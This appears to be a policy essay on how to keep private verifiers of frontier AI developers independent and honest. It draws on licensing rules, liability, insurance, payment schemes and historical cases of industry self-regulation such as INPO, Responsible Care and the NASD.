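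| First to receive the report | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |

The auditor has a narrower job than the verifier but firmer statutory rules, which is odd. The Under Secretary would probably ban result-based fees for verifiers too, but a later one could weaken that ban without Congress. The auditor's rules are also modest. They would forbid a bonus for a good result, but they would not stop a developer from dropping a strict auditor the next year. They do not mention job offers, and it is unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as a "financial interest."

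The test for verifiers could be very strict or very weak. A strict official could refuse to license a verifier that depends on fees from a handful of developers, since it is not independent of the AI industry in any ordinary sense. A more lenient official could accept a few disclosures and a promise. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules, a firmer deadline than the SEC had for its assignment system. But the bill requires each of the largest developers to "retain" a verifier, which suggests that the developer chooses it. An Under Secretary who tried to impose random assignment by regulation could expect a lawsuit.

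Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time is one of the bill's better safeguards, because the developer could not read the official report first and press the verifier to change it. State attorneys general could also ask to receive the reports, which would make it harder for one friendly federal office to suppress a bad finding. But the bill does not forbid a verifier from sharing a draft with the developer, who could press for changes then. Some discussion of drafts is useful because verifiers make factual mistakes. The Under Secretary could require verifiers to keep every draft and record each change the developer requested.

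The bill would also let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. But it does not require these backchecks, set a minimum number, require a different verifier to do them, or specify who pays. Verifiers and developers would have to keep their reports and supporting materials for five years, but the bill does not mention keeping a copy of the model. Congress could turn this power into a real safeguard by requiring a different team to recheck a random fifth of reports each year.

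Finally, GAO would report to Congress each year on barriers to entry for new verifiers and threats to verifiers' independence, and would recommend changes to the law. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, probably before most compulsory assessments had begun. Later reports could be more useful, but GAO would be studying the market as a whole, and it could find all the verifiers' finances in order even if their assessments were poor. Its work on hospital accreditation was so informative because state inspectors had revisited accredited hospitals. Without backchecks of AI verifiers, GAO would have no comparable results to study.

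### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City requires private audits of AI with little checking afterwards. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such software must get an independent audit for bias every year, publish a summary and tell job applicants about the software. The auditor cannot have helped develop or use the software, and cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the software's seller. But the employer or the seller usually chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody has to send the audit to the city.

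The audit is mostly arithmetic. If the software selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the auditor divides 30 by 40 and reports a ratio of 0.75 for women. The law sets no minimum ratio for employers.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these audits and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because many may not have used such software, and an employer could decide for itself that its software played too small a part to count. Outsiders could not tell whether an employer that had posted nothing was breaking the law, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance".

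In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about the software in the law's first two years. Some complaints may never have arrived, because three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

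That second look at the 32 companies was a kind of backcheck of the city's work, not of the private auditors'. Neither investigation repeated the bias calculations, so the published audits may all have been accurate. The case shows how easily an audit requirement can go unmet when nobody checks for missing audits. This problem should be smaller in frontier AI, since a licensing body would notice if one of five developers had no verifier. But telling from the paperwork alone whether the verifier had done its job well would be just as hard as in New York.

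### Strict independence when experts are few

Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Every rule that excludes people with ties to developers makes the shortage worse, and some rules exclude far more people than others.

Suppose that 60 people can lead an assessment of a frontier model, and that 35 of them left one of five large developers in the past two years, seven from each. Barring people from assessing any developer for two years after they leave one would leave 25 assessors, while barring them only from assessing their former employer would leave 53 for each developer. India's new rules for environmental auditors take the narrower approach, barring auditors who have, or have ever had, a financial interest in the company under audit, but not those with ties to other companies in the industry.

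The narrower ban carries some risk, because someone who left one developer may think like the rest of the industry or want a former rival to do badly. But the wider ban would remove more than half of the experts in this example, including many of those best able to notice when a developer was misleading them. Other rules would shrink the pool of experts much less. Few good assessors would refuse the job because they had to sell their shares in developers or could not discuss working for a developer while assessing it. Waiting periods for people who leave a verifier fall in between, since they make the job less attractive and the verifier may have to pay more to fill it.

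Rechecking also needs experts, but fewer than a broad ban would exclude. Repeating a fifth of all assessments adds about a fifth to the work, while the two-year ban would cut the number of people available to do it by 58 percent. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the backchecks never audited these plants, so they were not competing with the auditors for clients. The closest equivalent in AI would be the government institutes that already test models. Developers do not choose or pay the institutes' staff, and in the United States those staff are already subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees.

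## Putting the verifier's licence and money at risk

Rechecking a verifier's reports won't deter leniency unless the verifier loses something when caught. In Ball's scheme, the verifier would lose its licence and its clients would lose their legal protection.

### When one client's failure costs the others

In Ball's example, two developers, Company A and Company B, both want a certificate from Private Regulator C, the most lenient verifier. C oversees B badly, B's model causes a major harm, and the commission revokes C's licence. Both companies then lose their safe harbour, even though A's models harmed nobody. If the companies foresee this, both have a reason to avoid C. Ball concedes that this is a "blunt instrument", but expects that, because it is blunt, the commission will revoke licences only for serious misconduct.

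Ball leaves open whether A would lose protection only for later harms or also for earlier ones, and this affects how strong A's reason is to avoid C. Suppose the safe harbour is worth $50 million a year to A, C's leniency saves A $10 million a year, and a new certificate would take six months to get. If A loses protection only from the day of the revocation, it loses $25 million, so it should avoid C only if the chance of revocation is above 40 percent a year. If victims could also sue over harms from the previous three years, A would lose $175 million, so it should avoid C if the chance is above about 6 percent a year. The harsher rule is a much better deterrent, but it punishes A for relying on a verifier that the government had licensed.

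A can do little to protect itself except leave. It cannot inspect a competitor's models, so it has to judge C by reputation. At the first rumour of trouble, the safest thing A can do is move to another verifier, and C's other clients will reason the same way. C could lose most of its business before the commission finished investigating, as Andersen did after its indictment.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, partly so that they monitor one another. A developer could not escape this monitoring by changing verifiers. But the companies would need to see much of each other's work, which they would be reluctant to share.

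### A verifier too important to close

Suppose C certifies four of the five large developers. Revoking its licence would strip all four of protection at once, and any remaining verifier would need months to learn their systems. Officials would hear complaints from the developers and from businesses that use their models, and might well find a reason not to revoke it. Developers can foresee this, so a lax verifier becomes safer to use as more of the industry uses it, and Ball's device could encourage the crowding it is meant to prevent.

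In 2007, the economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer described a similar problem in banking. A government that would close one failing bank may rescue several that fail together, which gives banks a reason to take the same risks as each other.

American prosecutors faced a choice of this kind in 2005, when KPMG admitted helping wealthy clients evade at least $2.5 billion in tax. Andersen's collapse had left only four large audit firms, whose clients accounted for 99 percent of American public companies' sales, according to a 2003 GAO study. Indicting KPMG might have left only three. The Justice Department charged the firm with conspiracy but agreed to drop the charge if it paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and gave up some of its tax business. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy.

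Fear of losing another audit firm was probably not the only reason KPMG avoided conviction, since it had confessed and cooperated while Andersen had gone to trial. KPMG paid about 900 times Andersen's fine but stayed in business. A decade later, it was using inspection lists stolen from the PCAOB.

Governments do sometimes punish large audit firms. In 2006 Japan's financial regulator barred ChuoAoyama, one of the country's four largest, from most company audits for two months because some of its accountants had helped the cosmetics and textile company Kanebo falsify its accounts. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the firm's international partner, set up a second Japanese firm that took on some of the clients. ChuoAoyama changed its name, but it never recovered and closed in 2007 after another scandal. Regulators may find it easier to suspend a firm when its clients can move to another, but even a short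 suspension can destroy a firm that depends on its reputation.

A licensing body therefore needs penalties milder than closure, such as fines, a ban on taking new clients, or the removal of whoever signed a bad report. Ball's proposal does not mention fines, but a legislature could add them. Verifiers could plan how to hand their staff and records to a competitor, much as large banks must plan for their own failure. The law could also let innocent clients keep their protection for a few months while they find a new verifier. This grace period would make officials more willing to revoke a licence, but it would also give A less reason to avoid C.

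### What would cost a verifier its licence

The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give officials less choice. It tells the Under Secretary to write regulations under which certain findings require revocation, and it lists six of them:

| Finding | Must the verifier be at fault? |
|---|---|
| The plan it submitted to get its licence is materially misleading or inaccurate | Not necessarily, since a mistake could be innocent |
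| It departs from that plan in a way that seriously impairs its work | Usually |
| A change compromises its independence from the AI industry | Not necessarily, since a new owner could cause this |
| A model it verified fails to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low | No, but the verifier may have a defence |
| New technology makes its methods obsolete | No |
| It fails to meet its other obligations under the bill | Usually |

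Ball would revoke a verifier's licence for negligence, but under the bill a verifier could lose its licence for approving an unsafe model, even if it had been careful and nobody had yet been harmed. To keep the licence, it would have to report the weakness, recommend adequate corrections, and show that the failure came from the developer's refusal to make them and not from any deficiency in the verifier's own work.

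Suppose a verifier warns that a model could help someone build a biological weapon and recommends a filter for dangerous requests. The verifier has a good defence if the developer ignores the advice, but it may lose its licence if the developer installs the filter and users easily get around it, because the recommended correction was inadequate. The defence gives verifiers a reason to report problems, even after a favourable finding. A verifier that decides such a finding no longer holds must tell the developer and the government within seven days.

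Compulsory revocation does not entirely solve the problem of a verifier that is too important to close. Somebody must first find that a model's benefits did not outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an official who feared the consequences could avoid doing so. Expert panels would advise on revocation, and their advice would be harder to ignore if the panels published it. The Under Secretary could also write rules on when a verifier must correct its work instead of losing its licence.

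The verifier's clients would need a replacement quickly, because the bill's section on verification gives them no grace period. A three-month gap could cost a developer about $90 million in daily penalties, unless the government decided not to pursue a developer that had done nothing wrong.

### Paying verifiers unless they miss something

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) built a mathematical model of Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market to find out how the government should pay private verifiers. They recommend something close to taking away a verifier's income when it misses a danger.

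In the model, each verifier first decides whether to invest in good tests. With good tests, it loses 1 unit per client before any government payment and, in the main example, catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time. With poor tests, it breaks even and catches no unsafe companies. AI companies then race in pairs to bring a new product to market. A company that skips safety work moves one and a half times as fast as a safe one, but it has a 60 percent chance of a disaster that would lose it the prize. If the verifier catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company.

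The companies see how good the verifier's tests are before they decide how to behave. They can always work safely, never work safely, or work safely only when the tests are good.

Bova and colleagues compare two payment schemes, using a payment of 1.2 units. Under the bounty scheme, the government pays a verifier only for catching an unsafe company. Under the scheme they call vigilant, it pays every verifier but takes the money back from one that missed an unsafe company. The verifier's profits are as follows:

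| What companies do | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, poor tests | Vigilant, good tests | Vigilant, poor tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never work safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Work safely only when tests are good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because good tests deter companies from unsafe work, which leaves the verifier with nobody to catch. The verifier then loses money and stops investing in tests, and the companies return to unsafe work. A larger bounty would not help, because a verifier that catches nobody earns no bounty. Under the vigilant scheme, the verifier keeps its payment when its tests deter unsafe work and loses it when poor tests let unsafe work through.

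If companies adjust their behaviour to the tests, good tests are the better choice under the vigilant scheme when:

payment > extra cost of good tests ÷ (1 − c²)

Here c is the chance that poor tests catch an unsafe company. If poor tests catch no unsafe companies, the payment has to exceed 1 unit, the extra cost of good tests. If they catch half of them, the payment has to exceed 1.33 units.

The vigilant scheme still has a weakness, because poor tests are more profitable than good ones when companies work safely whatever the verifier does. In simulations where 50 verifiers and 50 companies tended to copy whoever was doing best, verifiers sometimes grew complacent and unsafe companies returned. Very generous payments reduced this problem but led to over-regulation, because verifiers kept slowing companies down even where society would have accepted the risk.

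Laffont and Tirole reward an agency for damaging evidence, much as a bounty would, to persuade it to reveal what it knows. Bova and colleagues assume that a verifier reports whatever it finds, so the government must persuade it to look. A verifier that forfeits a payment whenever it fails to report a danger has reason to do both, and outsiders, who usually can't tell whether it missed the danger or hid it, don't need to know which happened.

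The recommendation depends on some strong assumptions, the most important being that the government always discovers what a verifier missed. If it discovered only a tenth of these failures, the payment would have to be more than ten times the extra cost of good tests. A verifier that could save $5 million a year through careless work would then need to have more than $50 million a year at risk. At a discovery rate of 1 percent, it would need more than $500 million. Backchecks would raise the discovery rate and so greatly reduce the amount that has to be at risk.

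The model also matches companies with verifiers, so no company can choose a lenient one. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that companies would probably pay more for a favourable verifier, and they leave collusion and capture to future research. They also doubt that many firms would want a business that one missed violation could ruin. They find that a regulatory market causes less over-regulation than a government agency, but this is less impressive than it sounds because their agency always uses good tests and never loosens regulation when risks are low.

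### The FRONTIER Act's shield for verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a careless verifier would have little to lose except its licence. The bill gives verifiers immunity unless their wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone, and it defines wilful misconduct narrowly. The definition comes from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The verifier must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. A verifier that skipped half its tests to save money might not meet that definition.

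Victims would need clear and convincing evidence of all this. They could not demand the verifier's internal documents, the most likely source of evidence of intent, until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. A verifier that had followed the bill and the government's guidelines would automatically win. The shield covers only losses from a catastrophe, so a developer could still sue over leaked trade secrets.

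There is a good case for protecting verifiers from some liability. The verifier in the earlier examples made $5 million a year from each client, while a disaster could cost $98 billion. Few careful organisations would accept that risk, and a nonprofit such as METR might not survive the legal fees from a single case. The firms still willing to do the work might be those with few assets to lose. Unlimited liability would also make verifiers even more cautious. If verifiers were protected, victims could still sue the developer, which built the model and has far more money.

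But immunity removes a check that doesn't depend on officials. A court can award damages even when the Under Secretary is reluctant to close an important verifier. Liability can also make an organisation police its own people, as the Supreme Court reasoned in *ASME v. Hydrolevel*. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a poorly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

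Congress could take a middle course and make verifiers liable for gross negligence up to a fixed limit. If the limit were five times the yearly fee, a verifier paid $20 million a year could owe up to $100 million. An insurer might cover that amount, which is more than the $60 million that the verifier with two clients would lose if it lost its licence.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

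European courts spent more than a decade deciding whether a private inspector should pay for harm done by its client's products. Under European law, a manufacturer of breast implants must get approval from a "notified body", usually a private company that the manufacturer chooses and pays. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted telling staff to hide the evidence before inspections. By the time French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, at least 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court sentenced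 Mas to four years in prison for fraud. PIP was bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued for €40,000 in Germany. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone. In February 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, although they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. In June 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2020 it held in another case that patients could in principle claim damages from a notified body, and sent that case back to a lower court.

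French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, and France's highest civil court reopened the matter in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the firm negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women.

TÜV Rheinland maintained that it was a victim of PIP's fraud, and the hidden evidence lends that argument some support. But much of the litigation was about what the law had required the firm to check. The FRONTIER Act would raise the same question, since following its rules would be a complete defence for a verifier. If those rules did not require surprise checks or a review of raw test records, a verifier could skip both and still be protected from lawsuits. The European Union has since changed its rules to require notified bodies to make at least one surprise visit every five years.

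### Making developers buy insurance

Under LawAI's alternative, compulsory liability insurance, insurers would do part of a verifier's job by pricing a developer's risk. Suppose a developer must carry $1 billion of cover and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing that much damage. The insurer would charge at least $10 million a year. If a new safeguard halved the risk, the insurer could cut the premium by $5 million, giving the developer a reason to adopt it. If the insurer overlooked a danger and a court held the developer liable, the insurer would have to pay, and no official would need to prove that it had been lenient.

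LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) points out that premiums tied to safety standards would reward careful developers. Compulsory insurance would also guarantee victims some compensation, but who is covered depends on the policy's terms. French law required PIP to have liability insurance, but its policy covered only women treated in France. In 2020 the European Court of Justice held that the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality did not apply to that limit.

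Insurance also depends on liability, because an insurer pays only what its client owes. If Ball's safe harbour blocked a claim over misuse of a model, the insurer would owe nothing and have no reason to prevent the misuse. The FRONTIER Act leaves developers open to tort suits, so it would fit better with compulsory insurance. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), a set of comments on the state report of that name, argues that liability rises automatically with risk and lets developers, which often know their systems best, choose the cheapest effective precautions.

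Ball thinks courts are a poor place to settle such matters. By Ball's figures, only about half the money paid out in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Lawyers tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another is more to blame, and judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI could set its safety standards. These problems are real, but they seem to support a compensation programme like the one for vaccines more than a safe harbour that leaves victims of misuse with no claim against the developer.

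### Whether anyone would sell the insurance

Insurers are already trying to avoid covering AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but AI developers also face a severe shortage of cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act.

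Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. One fault in a popular AI model could harm thousands of customers at once, so spreading the risk achieves little. Insurers also know much less than developers about how the models work and whether the safeguards exist. CSIS therefore wants governments to license independent verifiers to give insurers better information. On that view, insurance would need verifiers rather than replace them. An insurer that chose and paid the verifier would at least want an accurate answer.

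The $98 billion disaster in the earlier examples would cost more than 300 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Once damages exceed the insurance and everything the developer owns, neither company has a financial reason to prevent further damage. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover such losses through a compulsory programme that charges each developer according to its risk. He accepts that governments could not pay for an existential disaster either.

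Investors could also put up the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which governments could require developers to issue as a condition of a licence. Investors place money in a separate fund, and the developer pays them regular interest for taking the risk. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the investors lose that money. Because the fund already holds the cash, the payout does not depend on an insurer's solvency. But investors would demand high interest for a risk they could not estimate, and the bonds would cover only as much as they were willing to lose.

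### How insurers could be lenient

An insurer with its own money at risk may still be careless, because it cannot lose more than it has. Suppose an insurer with $500 million in capital sells $5 billion of cover against a disaster with a 1 percent yearly chance. An insurer able to pay the full $5 billion would need at least $50 million a year in premiums to cover its expected loss. The first insurer's owners can lose only $500 million, so their expected loss is about $5 million a year. They could charge $20 million, win customers from more careful insurers and look successful until the disaster came. Capital rules are supposed to prevent this, but the government office setting them would have to judge how dangerous the models are, which insurers were supposed to do in its place.

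The insurance group AIG misjudged a similar risk before 2008. One of its subsidiaries sold protection against losses on debts that included many of the overrated CDOs. AIG would have to pay if those investments failed, yet it took on so much risk that in September 2008 the US government had to rescue it with a loan of up to $85 billion. The contracts were not legally insurance, so the capital rules for insurers did not apply to them.

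*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) is more hopeful, and points out that car insurers paid for crash-test ratings and lobbied for airbags. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining. Trout concedes that insurers sometimes find it cheaper to reduce their clients' legal risk than to reduce harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. An AI insurer might likewise prefer a verifier that puts little in writing. Trout would limit this by requiring companies to disclose more about incidents and safeguards.

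A large developer might also try to meet an insurance requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. CSIS notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. A captive adds no independent judgement, because the developer is still assessing its own risk and covering it with its own money. A law that required insurance would therefore need to restrict captives.

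Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the developers would own together. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would have reason to insist that the others take precautions, and no single developer would control the board. Trout suggests that if developers refused to form one, the government could require them to buy catastrophe cover and make insurers offer it through a joint pool, though premiums would be higher and relations more hostile.

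## Industry bodies that policed their own members

American nuclear power companies already own a mutual insurer like the one Trout proposes for AI developers. The insurer relies on inspectors from a second body, which the same companies created after a serious accident. Chemical manufacturers and stock dealers have also tried to police themselves, with much worse results. Industry bodies know their industries well, but they answer to the companies they oversee, so they start out closer to being captured than a licensed verifier would.

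### Nuclear inspectors after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

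The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, set up after the 2010 disaster, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks preparing and writing up its findings. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other power companies for a single visit. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and how staff dealt with mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim only at meeting the items on a list.

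INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and showed them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A site with a 5 had to shut down, but INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, an honor one former executive likened to winning an Academy Award.

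The grades also affected insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the companies' mutual insurer, covers damage to the plants themselves. It could read the grades at INPO's office and charged less for sites with good ones. A company that left INPO would have had to prove to the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none had ever tried. The insurer therefore had a detailed, independent view of how each customer worked, which AI insurers lack.

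Legal authority over the plants belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses them, not to INPO. INPO needed the NRC's help in the case that made its reputation. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some workers were sleeping on the job. More than two years of further inspections, meetings, letters and pressure from fellow executives did not produce a response that satisfied INPO, and in March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut. INPO then convened a panel that condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several of its top executives lost their jobs.

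### How much of the improvement INPO can claim

By 2010 American nuclear plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns each year, and the oil spill commission reported that the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level. The commission gave INPO part of the credit. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), goes further and treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the companies' discovery that another bad accident anywhere could ruin them all. Rees writes that each company had behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island.

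Nobody can put a figure on INPO's contribution, because every nuclear power company joined and there is no comparison group. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* notes that the accident also led to more regulation and greater enforcement. Operators gained decades of experience too, and a power company loses money whenever a reactor stops. INPO probably still helped, since it found real problems and got executives to act on them.

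INPO also had failures. In 2002, after years of inspections by both INPO and the NRC, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant.

INPO's work also replaced a little public oversight. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports that special NRC teams examined how ten plants were managed in 1981, but that the NRC cut this to three to six plants a year because INPO had begun similar evaluations. Over a two-year period, the NRC also decided about 12 times not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings, unlike the NRC's notices, are not public, so the public did not learn that those problems might affect other plants.

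INPO officials told GAO that publishing its evaluations would make companies defensive and less candid, and encourage them to aim only for the legal minimum. This argument is reasonable as long as somebody outside the industry can still see the results, as the NRC could. From 1990 the NRC's inspector at each plant had to read INPO's reports and check that the company had disclosed any serious safety issue. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

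### The chemical industry's code without penalties

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. This fits a pattern that the researcher Jennifer Nash describes, in which trade associations impose environmental codes only where the public distrusts the whole industry.

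Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Members had to work continually to reduce pollution, for example, but each decided by how much. They assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider checked it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so.

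*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tested whether the programme worked. It used public government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. It weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with that expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members began improving faster while members continued at about their old pace. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test of whether companies changed after joining or leaving. King and Lenox therefore don't insist that membership made companies worse, but they are more confident that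 it did not make them better.

They suggest that the programme served as a "smoke screen". A company with poor practices could join, look much like its careful competitors and escape some of the pressure to improve. The association was protecting the industry's reputation, which it could do by changing what people thought as well as by reducing pollution.

In two 2013 studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16 percent between 1988 and 2001, but cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 percent. One explanation is that peer pressure may work best against failures that the public will notice. An explosion makes the news and embarrasses every chemical company, whereas routine emissions appear in a database that few people read.

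The association later toughened the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as replying to critics that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. By the middle of the decade members also needed outside certification of their management systems. King's article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, cites a federal report according to which his research with Lenox contributed directly to the reform. There is little evidence on whether certification reduced pollution, and both 2013 studies cover only the period before it began. A certified company can also have a well-documented system for managing pollution and still pollute.

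### Nasdaq's dealers and their association

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) had more power than either INPO or the chemical association. Federal law required it to police its members, and it could discipline them under SEC supervision. It also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where many of them made their living as dealers.

A dealer offers to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and keeps the difference, called the spread. In the early 1990s most Nasdaq prices could move in steps of an eighth of a dollar. But by unwritten convention, dealers quoted many stocks only in quarters, so the spread could not fall below 25 cents. A 25-cent spread cost a customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again $250, twice as much as a 12.5-cent spread. Among larger American companies' stocks priced above $10, about 78 percent traded in quarters. Dealers who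 offered better prices got phone calls complaining about it, and other dealers refused to trade with some of them.

In a 1996 report, the SEC showed that the NASD had known about this for years. At a June 1990 meeting of the NASD's trading committee, one member called the convention an "ethic", and the committee left the matter to a traders' association. In June 1992, a senior executive told the NASD's management in a memo that dealers were pressuring anyone who narrowed spreads. The NASD did not investigate either time. It worried mainly that wide spreads would drive companies to the New York Stock Exchange.

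Two academics, William Christie and Paul Schultz, exposed the convention in 1994 by studying ordinary price quotations. Within a day or so of the first newspaper reports, dealers in several leading stocks began quoting in eighths, and spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. The NASD denied the finding and commissioned research to discredit it. One contract with an outside economist let the NASD stop publication by paying $1,000.

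The NASD could be strict when its dealers wanted it to be. The dealers disliked small firms that traded against them through an automatic system for small orders, and the NASD subjected those firms to special inspections and delayed some of their membership applications. It was much more lenient when dealers refused to trade at their advertised prices. From 1991 to 1994 it brought only six formal cases for this against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the largest dealers. It brought 13 in 1995, after the SEC started asking questions. In 1992 an NASD executive congratulated staff on a disciplinary case by calling it good service to "our market maker customers", meaning the dealers.

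Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department found an explicit agreement among the dealers, but the SEC thought the convention could harm investors without one. The SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over about five years on better surveillance and enforcement. It also put regulation and the stock market into separate subsidiaries, gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board and half the seats on the subsidiaries' boards, and brought in professional hearing officers for disciplinary cases.

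This separation was incomplete, because the NASD still owned both subsidiaries. In 2005 the SEC issued another report criticizing the oversight of Nasdaq. The NASD sold its last shares in Nasdaq in 2006, and in 2007 it combined with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

### When competitors have a reason to police each other

The NASD failed even though it had the backing of a public regulator and could impose formal penalties. Its members had little to fear from each other's misconduct, because every dealer earned more when the others kept spreads wide, at investors' expense. A nuclear power company, by contrast, risked losing its own reactors if it tolerated carelessness at another company.

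As a matter of money, a company gains from policing a competitor when:

r × (S − G) > c

Here r is how much the policing reduces the yearly chance of a disaster at the competitor. S is the harm the disaster would do to the company through new restrictions and lost public trust, G is what the company would gain by winning the competitor's customers, and c is what it spends on the policing.

American nuclear power companies mostly served their own territories when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so they stood to gain almost nothing from an accident at another company. AI developers sell to the same customers. Suppose a disaster at one developer would cost a second developer $20 billion in lost business but bring it $8 billion from new customers. The second developer would lose $12 billion overall, so cutting the chance of that disaster by one percentage point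 a year would be worth $120 million a year to it. If the new customers were worth $25 billion, the second developer would gain $5 billion from the disaster and have no financial reason to prevent it.

Even a company that would benefit from policing may prefer to let others pay for it. INPO dealt with this by charging each company according to how many reactors it owned. Its budget was $99 million in 2010. King and Lenox add that cooperation is easier in a small group, which helps explain why 26 power companies did better than the chemical association's 180 or so members. Frontier AI has even fewer companies.

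| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | NASD before 1996 | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one member's failure on the rest | Could close every plant | Damaged a shared reputation | Wide spreads enriched them all | Could bring restrictions on all, or new customers |
| Public regulator | NRC, which could close plants | None that enforced the code | SEC, which acted late | No American agency with powers like the NRC's |
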